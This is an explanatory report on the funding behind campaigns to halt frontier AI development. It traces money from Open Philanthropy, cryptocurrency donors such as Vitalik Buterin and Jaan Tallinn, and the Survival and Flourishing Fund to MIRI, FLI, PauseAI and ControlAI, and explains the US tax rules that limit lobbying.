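# Who pays for the campaigns to halt frontier AI development

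## What the campaigns demand and how AI safety work is funded

Halt advocacy is public or political work for a pause, a ban or an international agreement that would stop the development of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Much of the advocacy concerns superintelligence (ASI), AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Advocates fear that developers will build ASI before anyone knows how to control it, and that human extinction could follow. The campaigning organisations are nonprofits with little to sell, so they depend on donors. These include foundations, other grant-making bodies, and individuals ranging from people who became rich in software or cryptocurrency to members of the public who give small sums.

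### Four demands

Campaigners often use "pause", "halt" and "ban" interchangeably, but the policies they propose differ in what they would stop and for how long.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called for a temporary pause. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign. He wrote in TIME that month that six months would be better than nothing, but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it".

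PauseAI (2024) kept the GPT-4 threshold but set no end date. It asked for a pause on training anything more powerful until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Developers passed GPT-4 some time ago, so the same wording today would stop all frontier training, whereas in March 2023 it would only have delayed the next generation of models.

A legal ban on superintelligence is a narrower demand. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. The quotation comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Such a ban would apply only to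 ASI in principle, but in practice a legislature would have to set the limit somewhere short of it. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, so a cautious limit could also cover many ordinary models.

States could use a treaty to carry out any of the other demands. The case for one rests on a guess about how fast rivals would catch up. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries with no enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would ban AI systems above an agreed amount of computation, start negotiations on an international agency to enforce the cap, and protect whistleblowers. MIRI later wrote its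 own draft, with the United States and China leading the coalition. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet, and that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the United States' technological lead, and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse.

Most proposals for regulating AI would require less than this. Transparency rules let a developer train a more capable model once it has published or reported what the law requires. Safety-testing rules allow such training by default, unless the tests find a problem serious enough to block the model. Under company-led "pacing", developers slow their own work, alone or by agreement with competitors, and decide for themselves when to speed up again. A pause, a halt or a ban prohibits training more capable models by default, so the developer has to stop. The boundary between testing and a halt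 is not perfectly clear, because a testing regime that no developer could pass would amount to a halt until safety is shown.

### The organisations and the sources of money

From 2000 until about 2022, MIRI, an American charity, worked mainly on the technical problem of building smarter-than-human AI safely. It now campaigns for an international halt. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 (MIRI, 2025).

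PauseAI recruits and trains volunteers, organises protests and makes small grants to its own activists. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, its global organisation is legally a Dutch foundation dating from February 2024, with an unpaid board led by Joep Meindertsma.

ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and runs, lobbies politicians, produces videos and has drafted bills for Britain and the United States. According to its *About Us* page, it is a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation in the United States.

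The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, both campaigns and makes grants. Its *Finances* page reports spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations. FLI spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, more than four-fifths of what MIRI spent in total.

The largest AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

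The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also recommends grants. Some of its support comes as matching pledges, in which it gives a set sum for each dollar that other donors give, up to a limit. In late 2025, SFF pledged up to $1.6 million in matching funds to MIRI, with the amount depending on how much other donors gave by the end of December.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is funded largely by one gift. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made what FLI describes as a major unconditional contribution in 2021. Part of it serves as an endowment, which FLI drew on in 2025 to cover a shortfall in its income. FLI refuses money from governments, large technology companies and companies that seek to build artificial general intelligence. It says Buterin has no role in its decisions. Tallinn, who has given FLI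 money in the past, has sat on its five-member board since the beginning. He also funds SFF, so counting SFF and FLI as separate funders can make the pool of independent donors look wider than it is.

Donors also fund work through regranting platforms. On Manifund, the main example in this field, they give budgets to individuals who choose projects on their behalf, and anyone can also back a listed project directly. Some individuals give directly to organisations.

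### What US law allows each kind of body to do

In the United States, an organization's legal form determines how much of a donor's money it can spend on lobbying. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, applies the rules.

Lobbying has a fairly narrow meaning here. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Chung, 2025), defines it as contacting legislators about legislation, urging the public to contact them, and advocating for or against legislation. An appeal to the public can count even if it names no bill, but nonpartisan research generally does not count. In a nonbinding letter of general information, the IRS (2004) added that foundations may discuss broad social problems and contact executive officials about regulations and other nonlegislative policy. Much halt advocacy therefore falls outside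 the definition. Asking a senator to sponsor a bill would be lobbying, but a technical report on how to monitor AI chips normally would not be, nor would a request that White House staff open talks with China.

Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code come in two kinds, and gifts to both are tax-deductible. A public charity gets its money from a range of sources. It may lobby, but lobbying cannot be a substantial part of its activities. By default, the IRS decides case by case whether lobbying is substantial, considering staff and volunteer time as well as money. Chung notes that courts have accepted lobbying at between 5 and 20 percent of spending, though no percentage is decisive.

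A public charity that wants more certainty can elect an "expenditure test" with fixed limits. On the scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the allowance begins at 20 percent of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its exempt purposes and falls in steps to 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million, with a ceiling of $1 million a year. If a charity of MIRI's size made this election and all of its $7.1 million counted, the allowance would be

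$225,000 + 5% × ($7,100,000 − $1,500,000) = $505,000.

Only a quarter of that, about $126,000, could go to grassroots lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to press legislators. A charity of FLI's size would be capped at $1 million, about 2 percent of what FLI spent in 2025. The share of its budget that a charity can spend on lobbying therefore shrinks as the charity grows. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and can lose its tax exemption if it does so persistently.

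A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) that gets its money from few sources, often a single family. It cannot elect the expenditure test. According to Chung, it pays a 20 percent tax on whatever it spends on lobbying, and a further 100 percent if it does not correct the expenditure in time. A manager who knowingly agrees to the spending may owe tax personally. Congress taxed lobbying by foundations instead of making it a crime, but the rates effectively prohibit it for most of them.

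A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit if the lobbying serves its social welfare purpose, and the IRS accepts lobbying as its primary activity. Donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. The Supreme Court upheld this division in 1983, in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. The justices reasoned that Congress had only declined to subsidise lobbying through the tax system and had not stopped anyone from speaking. They also noted that a group could run a 501(c)(4) for lobbying and a separate 501(c)(3) for everything else.

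| Legal form | Lobbying | Deductible gifts | Who can see donors' names on the annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | 20% tax on any amount, more if uncorrected | Yes | The IRS and the public |
| Public charity | No substantial part of activities, or a fixed allowance of up to $1 million a year | Yes | The IRS, for large donors |
| 501(c)(4) | No limit, within its purpose | Generally no | Nobody, though the IRS may ask for them |

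### Why a foundation may support a charity that lobbies

Foundations can fund charities that lobby, despite the tax on foundation lobbying. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it tries to influence a state legislature on mental health law as a minor part of its work. The foundation gives it a general-support grant, which is money for the charity's work as a whole. The foundation owes no tax, even if the charity later spends the grant on lobbying.

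A foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying owes the same tax as if it had done the lobbying itself. The IRS defines earmarking as an oral or written agreement that the grant will be used for lobbying. Without such an agreement, the charity decides how to use the money and its own lobbying limit still applies, so total tax-subsidised lobbying stays within the bounds Congress set for public charities. The IRS accepts a statement in the grant agreement that no such understanding exists, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), these rules apply whether or not the charity has elected the expenditure test.

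A foundation can also fund a project that includes some lobbying, as long as it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying. The IRS's *Specific project grants* limits the foundation's grants to the project each year to the part of the budget that covers other activities. If a charity plans a $1 million campaign on AI legislation and budgets $200,000 of it for lobbying, one foundation may give up to $800,000. If the charity then overspends on lobbying, the foundation owes no tax on that year's grant, provided it had no reason to doubt the budget. The overspending gives it reason to doubt later budgets, and the IRS cites a case in which a foundation became liable when the same charity overspent a second time.

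A foundation that makes a grant to a 501(c)(4) must bar lobbying with the money in the grant agreement and make "all reasonable efforts" to see that the recipient complies. This makes it hard for foundations to fund the lobbying of ControlAI's American arm. An individual who gives up the tax deduction faces no such restriction. Tax law did not stop a foundation such as Good Ventures from giving general support to a charity such as MIRI, however, so the reason large foundations kept away from halt advocacy must lie elsewhere.

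### What the records leave out

Tax returns are the most uniform source. Exempt organisations generally file a public Form 990 each year, or a Form 990-PF if they are private foundations. A foundation's return lists the grants it paid, so researchers can often find a gift there when the recipient does not name its donors. Recipients' returns reveal much less about who gave. They list contributors on an attachment, Schedule B, normally if they gave $5,000 or more in the year, but under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), public charities and 501(c)(4)s need not make names and addresses public. Since 2020, 501(c)(4)s have not had to give the IRS names on the form either. The amounts usually remain public, so a reader may learn that someone gave $2 million to a 501(c)(4) but have no way to learn who.

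Many public charities can also leave out donors who gave less than 2 percent of total contributions. In the IRS's own example, a charity that raised $700,000 need not list a person who gave $11,000. The IRS treats cryptocurrency as property, so a gift of coins should appear as a noncash contribution with a public description, but if a donor sells the coins first and gives the proceeds, the gift looks like any other cash donation. With the usual extensions, an organisation can file its return more than ten months after its year ends, so most gifts from 2026 will not show up until 2027.

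Grant databases fill some of these gaps. Coefficient Giving and SFF publish lists of grants with recipients and amounts, and Manifund shows the money going to each project. These lists cover institutional decisions, so they may omit personal gifts from the donor behind an institution. This matters a good deal where one or two people supply most of the money. Adding the lists together can also overstate total funding, because a grant to a regranting platform and the platform's later grant to a project may be the same dollars.

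For the rest, the public depends on what donors and recipients choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute names Buterin as its largest donor "by far" and reports more than 1,800 donations since its founding, but its finances page lists no amount for him or Tallinn. Organisations outside the United States follow other rules. PauseAI must publish certain information to keep its Dutch charitable status. Its first financial year ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, with the annual report due within six months after that, so its supporters had no annual accounts to consult for more than two years.

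## MIRI's donors while it was a research institute, 2000 to 2021

MIRI raised money for more than two decades before it began to campaign for a halt, and it later ran largely on gifts it had received as a research institute. It started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013.

### Thiel, McCaleb and the small donors

Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and venture capitalist, was the most important early backer. The institute's staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that income over the past year had been $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000, between a third and a half of the total. The institute spent about $500,000 a year, including a salary of $80,000 for Yudkowsky. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list last updated in November 2021, shows a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation and places it among past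 donors, meaning that it gave less than $500 of this in 2015 or later.

Other individuals gave large sums over a longer period. By November 2021 the same list showed totals of $1,085,447 for Jaan Tallinn, $750,000 for the software developer Loren Merritt and $564,197 for Edwin Evans, who chaired MIRI's board for several years. Some of these totals include matching funds that the gifts brought in.

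MIRI received its first large cryptocurrency gift in 2013, when Jed McCaleb, who created the payment network Ripple, donated XRP, Ripple's coin, then worth roughly $500,000. According to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, this was the largest single contribution in the institute's history up to then, and MIRI did not plan to convert all of it into dollars immediately. MIRI later said the gift made up 33 percent of its 2013 contributions, which would make it about $440,000 based on the total in its tax return.

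Small donors mattered more in these years than they did for some time afterward. In summer 2015 MIRI ran its biggest fundraiser yet, and Nate Soares (2015), then its executive director, reported that it raised $631,957 from 263 donors. This was 40 percent of MIRI's income that year and averaged about $2,400 per donor. The average includes some large gifts, because MIRI offered no matching and the people who would normally have funded a match gave directly instead.

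Soares had told donors what each sum would buy. With $250,000, MIRI could add one to three researchers to the three it had and the two about to start. With $500,000 it could grow to ten core researchers, and with $6 million it would set up a second team to try a different technical approach. The drive passed the $500,000 target but fell well short of the next, $1.5 million. MIRI's researchers also shared in four grants from a new AI safety programme that FLI ran that year with $10 million from Elon Musk and $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

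### Open Philanthropy's grants, 2016 to 2020

Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI directly in August 2016, with $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) called it its largest grant so far. The grant followed a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, a biotechnology entrepreneur who later joined MIRI's board.

Open Philanthropy published an unusually long explanation of the grant because it and other donors had found MIRI hard to assess. It reviewed MIRI's main line of research, the highly theoretical "Agent Foundations" agenda. One problem the agenda covered was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check. MIRI picked five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers, and eight outside academics also wrote reviews. The advisers included Paul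 Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that MIRI's research agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It compared the output under review to one to three years' work by an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models.

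Before the review, MIRI predicted that even if its work was good, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this and said it saw no compelling alternative. The review is therefore better evidence of what a careful funder believed in 2016 than of the value of the research.

Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and that this had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match what people want. It saw a risk of more harm of this kind. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and little hands-on experience of machine learning.

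It gave the money anyway, for several reasons. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and had helped to bring other researchers into the field. Open Philanthropy also felt that MIRI's senior staff deserved some payment for the large amount of time they had put into the review. A grant of $1.5 million a year would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any figure between zero and that amount, and chose $500,000 partly because of what the size of the grant would signal. It expected to renew the grant after a year but said it was unlikely to keep doing so two or three years later without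 a stronger case for the research.

The second grant, in October 2017, was much larger, at $3,750,000 over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* grant page, the main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. Given its advisers' opinions, it was still sceptical of the research on balance, but it now thought there was a "nontrivial chance" that the work would prove extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

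In June 2018 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $150,000 for a retraining program. It said MIRI would pay stipends, generally for three to six months, to programmers and other technical people who wanted to leave their jobs and move into AI safety.

Open Philanthropy gave little new argument for its next two grants. In February 2019 it awarded MIRI general support over two years, and that November it raised the total to $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page for 2019 says that the funder saw the pros and cons much as before. It also says that a committee on effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money, set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. By then outsiders had less information for judging MIRI's work, because MIRI had begun withholding many of its research results in early 2017.

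In February 2020 the same committee set the largest grant, $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) calculated that this and the second half of the 2019 grant together came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 percent of its expected budget. Good Ventures supplied $6,243,750 of the 2020 grant. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him and other funders replaced the money.

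The 2020 grant was the last general-support grant in the series, and it ran out at the end of 2021. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a reason for stopping, but MIRI's own finances and plans explain a good deal. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), MIRI did not need to raise more money for some time because it had received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and had decided to scale back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. Its last formal fundraiser was in 2019. The grant also expired before MIRI turned to public campaigning, so objections to halt advocacy cannot explain why Open Philanthropy did not renew it then, though they may help explain the lack of general support in later years.

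The five grants add up to $14,756,250, within $1,800 of the total that MIRI credited to Open Philanthropy in November 2021. Open Philanthropy also sent at least $150,000 through MIRI to a separate research group, AI Impacts. By April 2026, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed Open Philanthropy's total as $15,925,143, almost $1.2 million more. The list gives no dates or purposes, so some money may have reached MIRI after the published series ended.

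### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2017 and 2021

On 30 May 2017 an anonymous investor gave MIRI $1.01 million worth of ether, Ethereum's cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) calls the gift a surprise and the largest single contribution MIRI had received.

More donations followed in December, at the height of that year's boom in cryptocurrency prices. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that 358 donors gave $2,504,625, twice the highest target, and that 66 percent of it was in cryptocurrency. Buterin gave the most, $763,970 in ether (MIRI's annual review puts it $1,000 higher). Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in bitcoin, and three professional poker players matched other people's donations with about $300,000 in bitcoin.

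MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that cryptocurrency made up about 42 percent of the $5,849,500 MIRI received in contributions in 2017. Even without cryptocurrency, MIRI would have raised about $3.4 million, about 50 percent more than in 2016. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017 and saved most of the rest.

The gifts of 2021 were far bigger. On 13 May 2021, MIRI announced in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor had given it 3,001 MKR. MKR tokens carry voting rights in MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady price. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5,592,829 available in 2025.

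The day before the announcement, Buterin had given MIRI 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. He made his gift to FLI the same year. MIRI mentioned no conditions on the money it received. By November 2021 he had given MIRI a total of $5,411,216, more than any other individual MIRI named.

MIRI's accounts of its anonymous donors differ. The 2021 announcement identified the MKR donor as the person who gave $1.01 million in ether in 2017. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists them as two people and says the MKR donor also gave an unspecified amount in 2018.

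### Shares by source

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page collects MIRI's tax returns, with usable figures from 2010 onwards. Contributions from 2010 to 2021 totalled $58.2 million. The table divides this total using the gifts described above. It groups 2016 to 2021 together because Open Philanthropy paid several grants in instalments, so splitting them by award date would put some of the money in the wrong year.

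| Period | Open Philanthropy | Cryptocurrency donors | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | $0 | $0.5m (8%) | $6.1m (92%) | $6.6m |
| 2016–2021 | $14.8m (29%) | $22.7m (44%) | $14.1m (27%) | $51.6m |
| 2010–2021 | $14.8m (25%) | $23.2m (40%) | $20.2m (35%) | $58.2m |

The cryptocurrency column is a minimum. It includes McCaleb's gift in 2013, all cryptocurrency contributions in 2017, the two gifts of May 2021 and about $270,000 that Buterin gave at other times, but omits the anonymous gift of 2018 and smaller sums such as $113,226 from Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. MIRI raised $5.5 million in 2018, of which Open Philanthropy probably gave $1.4 million, so the anonymous gift cannot have been much more than $4 million. Adding $4 million would bring the cryptocurrency share for 2016 to 2021 to about 52 percent.

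Cryptocurrency donors gave MIRI more than Open Philanthropy did only because of donations made in May 2021. Until then, Open Philanthropy was MIRI's largest supporter by a wide margin. That month, two people gave nearly $20 million, more than Open Philanthropy's five grants combined. MIRI has observed that donors with cryptocurrency wealth give most in boom years, which makes their donations hard to budget for. In 2019, between booms, contributions fell to $4.5 million and MIRI spent $1.3 million more than it took in.

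### What the donors were paying for

Before 2013 the institute spent much of its effort writing for the public, talking to influential thinkers and running the Singularity Summit conference. Thiel's money therefore paid for a kind of advocacy, meant to persuade people that AI safety was a real problem worth working on. From 2013 MIRI asked for money to do technical research. Its targets for the 2015 fundraising drive were mostly about hiring researchers, and its December 2017 targets were about doubling the research staff. Open Philanthropy judged MIRI mainly on its papers. When MIRI thanked Buterin in 2021, it ranked his gift among the largest contributions to its "research program". None of these appeals or grant explanations proposed that governments stop AI development.

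However, the donors did not tie most of the money to research. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's grants were general support, and the only restriction MIRI reported on the MKR gift concerned timing. That restriction had a large effect on what the gift paid for, because MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of it in 2021. At least $13.1 million was left when 2022 began, and by then MIRI was reconsidering its whole strategy.

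MIRI ended 2021 with net assets of $29.6 million, enough for more than four years at that year's rate of spending. From 2022 to 2024 it spent $18.7 million and received $3.4 million in contributions, and its net assets fell to $15.2 million. These reserves allowed it to change its purpose without first finding donors who wanted a halt.

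## Cryptocurrency fortunes behind the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2021 to 2025

In May 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a joke cryptocurrency that it sold for several hundred million dollars. The ether he gave MIRI was a small part of what he gave away that month. FLI has funded itself largely with the proceeds since, including while it ran two of the best-known public appeals to stop AI development. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, also holds much of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and he gives away a good part of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

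### The Shiba Inu gift

Shiba Inu, a meme coin (a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble), appeared in August 2020. Its founder, known by the alias Ryoshi, said he gave half of all the coins to Buterin, according to Fortune (2021). The creators of two similar coins, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, did much the same. Stockhead's *Buterin recounts ‘insanely crazy’ Shiba Inu story* suggests that they hoped his name would give their coins credibility.

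Prices soared in the spring of 2021. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion* puts the peak value of Buterin's meme coins at about $13 billion and credits people in the effective altruism movement with encouraging him to sell many of them and give the money away. In May he sent more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and some other tokens to a COVID-19 relief fund in India. Fortune valued that gift at about $1.2 billion. At the same price, his original 500 trillion coins would have been worth about $12 billion, which is consistent with the $13 billion estimate.

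Nobody could have collected $12 billion, however, because selling half the supply of a coin pushes the price down long before the end. Buterin destroyed about 410 trillion of the coins a few days later by sending them to an address that no one can use. That left less than a tenth of his original holding, worth about $1 billion at the price of the India gift, for FLI and his own sales.

Buterin thought FLI could sell only a small portion of its share, but it sold roughly $500 million worth, according to a summary of his later account on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. FLI's tax return for 2021 valued the gift at about $665 million. Charities record donated coins at their market price on arrival, so the return may overstate what the sales brought in, and Buterin was giving a round number almost five years later. Either figure is roughly ten times what MIRI received in contributions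 from 2010 to 2021.

The Future of Life Institute calls the gift "unconditional", which in practice means Buterin cannot take the money back or decide how FLI spends it. FLI says the gift provides long-term stability and helps guarantee its independence. Endowments usually pay out around 5 percent of their value each year. FLI did only limited fundraising in 2025 and spent the equivalent of about 9 percent of $500 million, so its endowment will probably shrink over time unless its investments do very well. FLI has funded PauseAI.

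### FLI's two halt campaigns

In its open letter of March 2023, FLI asked for a six-month pause and proposed how to use it. It wanted labs and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. It also wanted policymakers to set up regulators for AI, track large pools of computing power, and make developers liable for harm. FLI stated in the letter that it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. No major lab announced a pause in response.

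FLI also organised the October 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public support building it. The one-sentence statement sets no time limit or threshold of computing power and does not specify which governments should act, which probably made it easier to sign. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

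A ban on superintelligence would cover fewer models than the pause FLI asked for in 2023, but it could last indefinitely. FLI didn't ask readers of either text to contact their legislators about a bill, so it could probably pay for both without using much of its lobbying allowance.

### Buterin's objections

In March 2026, Buterin publicly criticised how FLI was using his gift. He warned that large-scale lobbying and centralised AI safety policies could cause geopolitical tension and have unintended consequences, according to MEXC. CoinDesk (2026) reported that FLI had moved away from the approach he believed in, and that he had raised his concerns with FLI several times beforehand.

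He still approved of some of FLI's recent work. He was "heartened" by a declaration on "pro-human" AI that had brought together conservatives, progressives and libertarians, as well as people from America, Europe and China. He also mentioned FLI's research on how to avoid concentrating power through AI. He is open to some kinds of halt, too. In his essay *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he considered giving governments a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, if weaker measures such as liability rules were not enough.

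Buterin's gift to FLI is the largest cryptocurrency gift behind halt advocacy, but it is poor evidence that he wanted such advocacy. He gave the coins almost two years before the pause letter, expected them to raise far less, and later disliked some of what FLI did with the money. The gift was unconditional, so he had no power to cut FLI's budget.

### Tallinn's fortune and priorities

Tallinn, by contrast, still decides each year how much to give. He is an Estonian programmer who helped build the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype. He invested the money he made in technology startups, including DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, cites an estimate that Tallinn was worth $900 million in 2019. Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* calls him a billionaire and lists Anthropic among his early investments.

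By 2020 Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. Kahn reports that Tallinn gave the British company Faculty AI 350 ether in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoin in March 2020, worth about $316,000. The money paid for work on making AI systems fair, private, robust and explainable. Tallinn said he gave coins because selling them first would have incurred unnecessary capital gains tax and left less to give.

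Tallinn's published funding priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto, and global off-switches. The speed limits and off-switches come closest to what halt campaigners want, though an off-switch would give governments the means to stop AI systems without committing them to do so. One critic told Tallinn that the list put little real pressure on AI companies. He replied that it was more than a year old and badly needed an update.

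### How SFF chooses its grants

SFF uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", instead of a conventional grants committee. Tallinn developed it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, evaluators called recommenders work with the funders in an app over a series of meetings, and the funders always have the final say. *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021) lists two funders for the first round of 2021, both with cryptocurrency wealth: Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, the Ripple creator who had given MIRI its XRP in 2013. By 2025 Tallinn was the only funder.

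An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) normally begins by asking for a small, fast "speculation grant" from one of about 40 "speculators", who include Yudkowsky and Soares. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* gives the speculators' combined budget as about $20 million, all from Tallinn. Winning a speculation grant guarantees that the main round will consider the application. SFF later deducts the grant from whatever the main round recommends, but the applicant keeps the full grant even if the main round recommends less.

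SFF lets speculators allocate more money if the recommenders later like their choices, though the speculators never receive any of it themselves. In SFF's example, a speculator with $200,000 to allocate gives $50,000 to an institute and has $150,000 left. Recommenders in the next round judge that grant to be worth as much as $33,000 spent on the best use in that round. If Tallinn has set aside enough money to pay three times the assessed value, the speculator gains $99,000 and has $249,000 to allocate. If the recommenders had thought the grant worthless, the speculator would have gained nothing.

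**Value functions.** In the main round, each recommender enters a curve for each applicant, showing how much good every additional dollar would do. In the 2021 version of the app, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how far the line between them should bend. If the line is straight, the value of the next dollar after an applicant has received *x* dollars is

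v(x) = v₀ × (1 − x/L),

where v₀ is the value of the first dollar and L is the amount at which money stops being useful. Suppose a recommender gives a charity a v₀ of 1 and an L of $1 million. Once it has $500,000, its next dollar is worth 0.5. If the charity persuades the recommender that it could use $2 million, the same dollar is worth 0.75. Applicants therefore have a reason to ask for a lot.

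The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves. In 2021 the app then simulated them taking turns to give $1,000 to the applicant for whom they valued the next dollar most. One enthusiastic recommender could therefore get an applicant a large grant even if the others were indifferent. This helps organisations with controversial plans, which often do badly when a committee has to agree or averages its members' opinions.

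Tallinn enters a second set of curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender direct more of his money. In 2025 SFF added a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's opinions, and Tallinn could make some final adjustments himself. Of the 12 human recommenders, six worked in the main track, three in a fairness track and three in a freedom track.

His choices made a big difference to the result. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports a total of $34.33 million, compared with an advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million of this, although SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. The fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million, slightly less than expected.

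The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges in 2025 and lets applicants propose the matching rate. In an example from its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, an institute asks for $35,000 outright and a two-to-one match on $50,000 of outside donations. If the round results in a $100,000 recommendation, the institute receives the $35,000 and can claim the other $65,000 by raising $32,500 elsewhere.

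The app favours applicants who accept a match. It estimates the combined value of SFF's money and the outside donations, divides this by the value of SFF's money alone, and multiplies the recommenders' curves by the result. This can overstate the match's effect, because a gift counts even if the donor promised it before SFF announced the pledge or never heard of the pledge. Money from Tallinn or from bodies he funds does not count.

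### What the recommenders chose

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was a recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025, the last two times on the freedom track. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he says that he struggled to find worthy applicants in his first round, but that there were plenty by 2024 and more than the round could support in 2025. He worked well over the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely on rules of thumb. The precise-looking value functions rest on quick judgments like these.

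He saw the most value in organisations that move the AI policies of governments and labs in the right direction. These could include groups that advocate a halt, but also many that only want better testing or reporting.

Only a small share of the funding on SFF's 2025 list went to organisations campaigning for a halt. MIRI's $1.6 million was the third-largest recommendation, but less than 5 percent of the total. The largest, about $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Other large recommendations went to biosecurity, technical research and policy institutes. PauseAI and ControlAI do not appear on the list, which SFF says covers most but not all of its recommendations.

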